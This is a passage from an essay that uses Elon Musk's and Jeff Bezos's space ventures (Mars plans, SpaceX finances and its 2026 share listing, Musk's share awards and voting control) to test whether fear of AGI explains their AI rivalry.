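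Fear of China can explain why founders are still trying to build AGI in 2026, but not why they started. DeepMind was seven years old and OpenAI nearly two when China's AI plan came out. In the emails from OpenAI's first year, the rivals Musk and Altman worried about were Google, DeepMind and Facebook.

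## What space ventures show about the same founders

An AI founder can defend competing with the others by arguing that a worse person might misuse AGI. That argument doesn't apply to rockets, because a rival's base on Mars wouldn't endanger anyone on Earth. If Musk also insists on control and fights over credit in space, fear of AGI can't be his only reason for doing so in AI.

The closest comparison is Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin. He came to AI late, becoming co-chief executive of the start-up Project Prometheus in 2025.

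### Insurance against extinction and room to grow

Musk argued for settling Mars as a way for humanity to survive. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), he wrote that people would either stay on Earth until some disaster killed them all or settle other planets. He preferred Mars to the Moon because it is bigger, has an atmosphere and more resources, and has a day about as long as ours.

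A Mars settlement is insurance only if it can survive without Earth, and Musk thought that would take a million people. He estimated that sending each of them using Apollo's methods would cost $10 billion. He wanted to cut that to $200,000, about the price of an American house, by reusing rockets, refuelling them in orbit and making methane fuel on Mars. With 100 people per ship, a million settlers would need 10,000 flights. Earth and Mars line up for the trip every 26 months, so he expected the job to take 40 to 100 years from the first ship.

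In a passage quoted by Inverse, Musk wrote that he was accumulating assets mainly "in order to fund this" and had no other real motivation. By OpenAI's account, he also told his partners privately that year that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, which makes the claim more believable. But in 2022 he led a $44 billion purchase of Twitter. He told his biographer Isaacson that civilisation would never become multiplanetary unless the "woke-mind virus" was stopped, so he could count even Twitter as spending on Mars. Because the Mars goal can justify almost any purchase, it is a poor predictor of what he'll buy next.

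Musk told *Rolling Stone* that a second planet would protect civilisation from "man-made or natural" disasters, according to Futurism's *Musk Branching Out*. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in a million for asteroids and comets, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI. These rough guesses suggest that Mars would help against pandemics but do little about the largest danger, since a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. Someone who cared only about survival would probably have put AI safety ahead of rockets, but Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, about a decade before he began to worry about AI.

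*The Economist* called it a mistake to settle other planets in order to make Earth expendable. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, discusses this criticism. It is unfair to Musk, because someone can want a backup for Earth without considering Earth expendable, just as people insure their houses without wanting them to burn down.

Bezos worries about growth instead, and argued in a 2019 talk that if energy use keeps rising, people will eventually have to ration energy or move industry off the planet. He wants to house a trillion people in giant rotating structures in space, an idea he took from Gerard O'Neill, who taught at Princeton when Bezos was a student there. In Next Big Idea Club's *Astrotopia*, the religion scholar Mary-Jane Rubenstein mocks this as a plan to leave Earth so we can keep chilling our beer.

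Bezos's arithmetic is right if growth continues. The Earth receives roughly 8,500 times as much solar power as people use, and we would need all of it in about 300 years at 3% annual growth, or 900 years at 1%. American electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share offering. AI data centres have since raised that rate, but a problem that may be 900 years away is a weak reason to build rockets now.

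Still, Bezos has paid for his belief. He said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to finance Blue Origin, which took 24 years to reach orbit. He had talked about space colonies in a high-school graduation speech in 1982, long before he was rich. He may also want a monument, like the rich men who paid for observatories, but he hasn't behaved like someone looking for a quick return.

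### From Mars to the Moon and into orbit

Musk's 2017 plan was to begin test flights in 2020 and send ships to Mars from 2023, according to *How Elon Musk Plans to Create a ‘Self-Sustaining City’ on Mars* (Jenkins, 2017). Starship, the rocket meant for those trips, first flew in 2023 and had made 12 test flights by the end of May 2026. SpaceX hoped to start delivering cargo to orbit with it later that year.

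Musk's destination has changed too. In January 2025 he wrote that SpaceX was going straight to Mars and that the Moon was a distraction. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while Mars would take more than twenty. In its share-offering document, SpaceX calls the Moon a "stepping stone" to Mars and a way to expand AI computing.

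The newest goal is to put data centres in orbit, starting as early as 2028. SpaceX argues that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground, and that power grids on Earth can't keep up with AI. Google announced a similar experiment, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025, so the idea is more than an excuse for Musk's merger. Satellites need large radiators because a vacuum carries no heat away, so cooling is harder than DW's *Will SpaceX's IPO fund life on Mars — and a trillionaire?* (2026) suggests when it describes the vacuum of space as a source of free cooling.

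Musk may have kept his goal and found a faster route, as Drexler did when he turned from space colonies to nanotechnology. But each change also suited the business, because NASA pays SpaceX to develop a Moon lander and investors in 2026 wanted AI. In the first quarter of that year, SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment for AI and $0.9 billion on developing Starship. Putting AI first makes sense if it eventually pays for Mars. We'll know more about his priorities if AI makes a profit and he has to choose where to spend it.

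### Who pays for what inside SpaceX

SpaceX earns most of its money from Starlink, which provides internet access by satellite. The share-offering document gives these figures for 2025, including xAI as if SpaceX had already owned it:

| Business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Starlink | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
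| AI, including the social network X | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

The rocket business lost money only because it spent $3 billion developing Starship. The AI business lost more than Starlink earned.

The February 2026 merger of SpaceX and xAI valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and gave the indebted xAI access to SpaceX's money. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, concludes that SpaceX is a Mars company and everything else it does is infrastructure for the trip, since settlers would need robots, and the robots would need AI that works without waiting for signals from Earth. SpaceX describes itself the same way, but its spending looks more like an AI company's. SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion in AI.

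SpaceX began trading on 12 June 2026. It offered about 556 million shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in all. Betz and Revell's *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire* (2026) put the company's value at $1.77 trillion and Musk's fortune at about $1.1 trillion. WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) put the company's value at $1.96 trillion at the first trade.

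By mid-September SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion and Musk more than $900 billion, according to Maréchal (2026) in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. Estimates of Musk's wealth depend on which shares are counted. Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, notes Musk's objection that he hasn't yet earned some of the shares, which make up about a fifth of his stake.

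SpaceX invested $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). At that rate, $75 billion would last about a year.

One customer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in that quarter, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* says it was probably Anthropic. If so, Musk is selling compute to one of the leaders in the race he says he entered to make AI safer. Someone who couldn't bear to see a rival build AGI first would be unlikely to do that. Money explains the sale better, whether he wanted it or needed it, though he may also trust Anthropic more than OpenAI or have had processors that xAI couldn't use.

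### A billion shares for a city on Mars

Musk's salary at SpaceX is $54,080. In 2026 the board also gave him two large awards of restricted shares, which he can't keep until he meets the conditions:

| | Mars award | Orbital computing award |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 January 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Shares | 1 billion, in 15 parts | About 302 million, in 12 parts |
| Market-value targets | $500 billion to $7.5 trillion | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion |
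| Further condition for every part | A permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars | Data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year |

SpaceX was already worth enough on its first day of trading to meet the first three market-value targets for Mars. The other conditions are much harder. A hundred terawatts is nearly 30 times the world's average electricity output. Musk also has to be working for SpaceX when the board certifies each result. If the first ship leaves in 2028 and the city takes 40 years to build, which was his most optimistic estimate in 2017, he will be about 97 when it is finished.

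The Mars award adds almost nothing to Musk's financial incentive. He already owned nearly 4.8 billion SpaceX shares outright. If the company's value rises from $1.77 trillion to $7.5 trillion, those shares gain about $2 trillion with or without a colony. The award's billion extra shares would then be worth about $570 billion, but if he has a 1% chance of earning them, their expected value is less than $6 billion.

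The award also doesn't prove that Musk believes in building a city on Mars, since he gave up nothing by accepting it. A promise to spend his own fortune on the city would be better evidence. At the $200,000 ticket price he hoped for in 2017, moving a million people there would cost $200 billion, less than a quarter of his fortune.

The award did attract attention. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, counts 63 uses of the word "Mars" in the share-offering document and suggests that SpaceX designed the award partly to create excitement about the listing. Young and Docherty, in *An anticipatory regime of multiplanetary life*, report that SpaceX's talk of Mars reliably makes headlines and that thousands of people reply to Musk's posts. SpaceX will probably never have to hand over the shares, so publicity may be reason enough to promise them.

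The awards also give Musk votes he can use now, ten for each restricted share. Before the listing he had 85.1% of the votes, counting options he could exercise. Without the awards he would have had about 81%, so the extra votes make little difference for now.

The two awards would matter if Musk sold or gave away his other shares. When he sells a ten-vote share, it normally becomes an ordinary share with one vote. If he parted with every share he has earned and the other holders of ten-vote shares kept theirs, the awards would still give him about 45% of all votes and more than three-quarters of the votes attached to ten-vote shares. Holders of those shares elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove him as chief executive or chairman. He could therefore give up hundreds of billions of dollars and keep running SpaceX for as long as the awards remained in place.

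The orbital computing award replaced an earlier award from xAI, under which Musk had already earned about 25 million ordinary shares, worth $3.4 billion at the listing price. SpaceX cancelled those shares and granted him restricted shares that he may never earn but that carry about 120 times as many votes. He gave up less than half a per cent of his fortune, and there may have been tax reasons, but the exchange fits a desire for control much better than a desire for money.

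Musk has an obvious reason to want control of SpaceX if he means to go to Mars, because shareholders who wanted profits would probably stop him. But at Tesla he said shareholders should be able to dismiss him if he went "insane", and SpaceX's shareholders can't, even though he had the votes to choose the rules there. So his remark at Tesla deserves less weight than it seemed to at the time.

### Profit and purpose among space entrepreneurs

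The anthropologist David Valentine's 2012 article *Exit Strategy* draws on his fieldwork among American commercial space entrepreneurs, engineers and enthusiasts. An exit strategy is an investor's plan for selling a stake, but in this group it could also mean leaving the planet. His subjects expected profits to get humans into space and settlement to create new profits, and they didn't treat either goal as a cover for the other. He argued that critics who see only capitalism at work have decided in advance to believe the talk of profit and dismiss the talk of settlement.

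*Extreme* (2012), the introduction to the journal's papers on outer space, similarly urged anthropologists to consider, but not try to predict, outcomes that neither they nor the people they study expect. Valentine later asked whether outer space makes "our critical tools inadequate" for thinking about people beyond Earth.

Valentine shows that founders can want both profit and the settlement of space, which makes it hard to sort them into believers and profiteers. Shapin found something similar among entrepreneurial scientists. But most commercial space companies were small and unprofitable in 2012, and their founders had seldom had to choose between a large profit and settling space, so Valentine's work doesn't show which they would choose. Fieldwork among enthusiasts also tends to miss those who gave up.

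The sociologist Richard Tutton (2021) analysed how Silicon Valley's space entrepreneurs describe the future. He treated their plans as "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of a good society that technology will bring about. In their plans, private enterprise and engineering overcome the limits of the Earth, and political change plays little part. This resembles the "solutionist" ethic that Nachtwey and Seidl found in technology entrepreneurs' writing. Like them, Tutton studied public statements, which are weak evidence of the entrepreneurs' motives.

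### Motives that appear in both fields

Musk's first space project was a 2001 plan to land a small greenhouse on Mars at his own expense. He wanted to revive public interest in space and expected no profit. The next year he founded SpaceX and put in about $100 million of the roughly $180 million he had made from selling PayPal. Rocket start-ups nearly always failed, so this was a poor way to make money, and it is some of the best evidence that he believed in what he was doing.

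Musk's gifts to OpenAI came to about 0.2% of his wealth, and the $10 million he gave to the Future of Life Institute for safety research was an even smaller share. He may have cared more about Mars than about AI. But he controlled SpaceX and didn't control either of the other two organizations, so he may also be willing to risk a lot only on projects he runs. The two explanations are hard to separate because he has rarely risked a lot on a project someone else ran.

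Tech founders have competed for credit in space as well. In November 2015 Blue Origin landed a rocket that had flown to the edge of space, and Bezos called a used rocket the "rarest of beasts". Musk publicly replied that SpaceX had made test flights and landings three years earlier. That December SpaceX landed a much faster rocket that had helped put satellites in orbit, and Bezos wrote "Welcome to the club!" No one's safety depended on who had landed first, but both men evidently cared about the credit. This makes it more likely that some of the rivalry in AI is about credit too.

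### Escape and empire

Maréchal sees Musk as one of several billionaires who want to replace democracy with rule by oligarchs and make ordinary people superfluous. Other critics say the rich are planning to escape a planet they have damaged. Thiel did once hope space might offer an escape from politics, but "escape" is a poor description of what Musk has built. Early settlers on Mars would live far worse than billionaires do on Earth, and SpaceX has taken nobody to Mars in nearly a quarter of a century.

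By March 2026 SpaceX had launched about 650 times, with a success rate above 99% for its Falcon rockets, and had reused one booster 34 times. It cites a NASA estimate that its Falcon 9 cut the cost of reaching orbit from $18,500 to about $2,700 per kilogram. *Evidently SF*, an essay on science fiction and SpaceX, examines what such rockets are evidence of, and for whom. They are good evidence that Musk can do things experts thought impractical, but much weaker evidence that he can build a city on Mars, which would also need food, medicine, air and a reason for a million people to stay.

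A more serious charge is that these founders want empires. In *Engineering Territory*, the political theorist Alina Utrata (2023) argued that Musk, Bezos and others with plans for colonies in space imagine space as empty territory that companies can create with technology and then govern privately. In its 2020 terms of service, Starlink asked customers to recognise Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority. The clause has little legal force, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Zitelmann, in *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, complains that SpaceX told investors little about who would own real estate there.

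Utrata writes about colonies that don't exist yet, but Musk already has the kind of power she describes. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, and it owned about three-quarters of all active manoeuvrable satellites in March 2026. In 2025 it flew 11 of the American military's 12 medium and heavy national-security launches. In September 2022 Musk, a private citizen, made a decision that governments normally make when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war.
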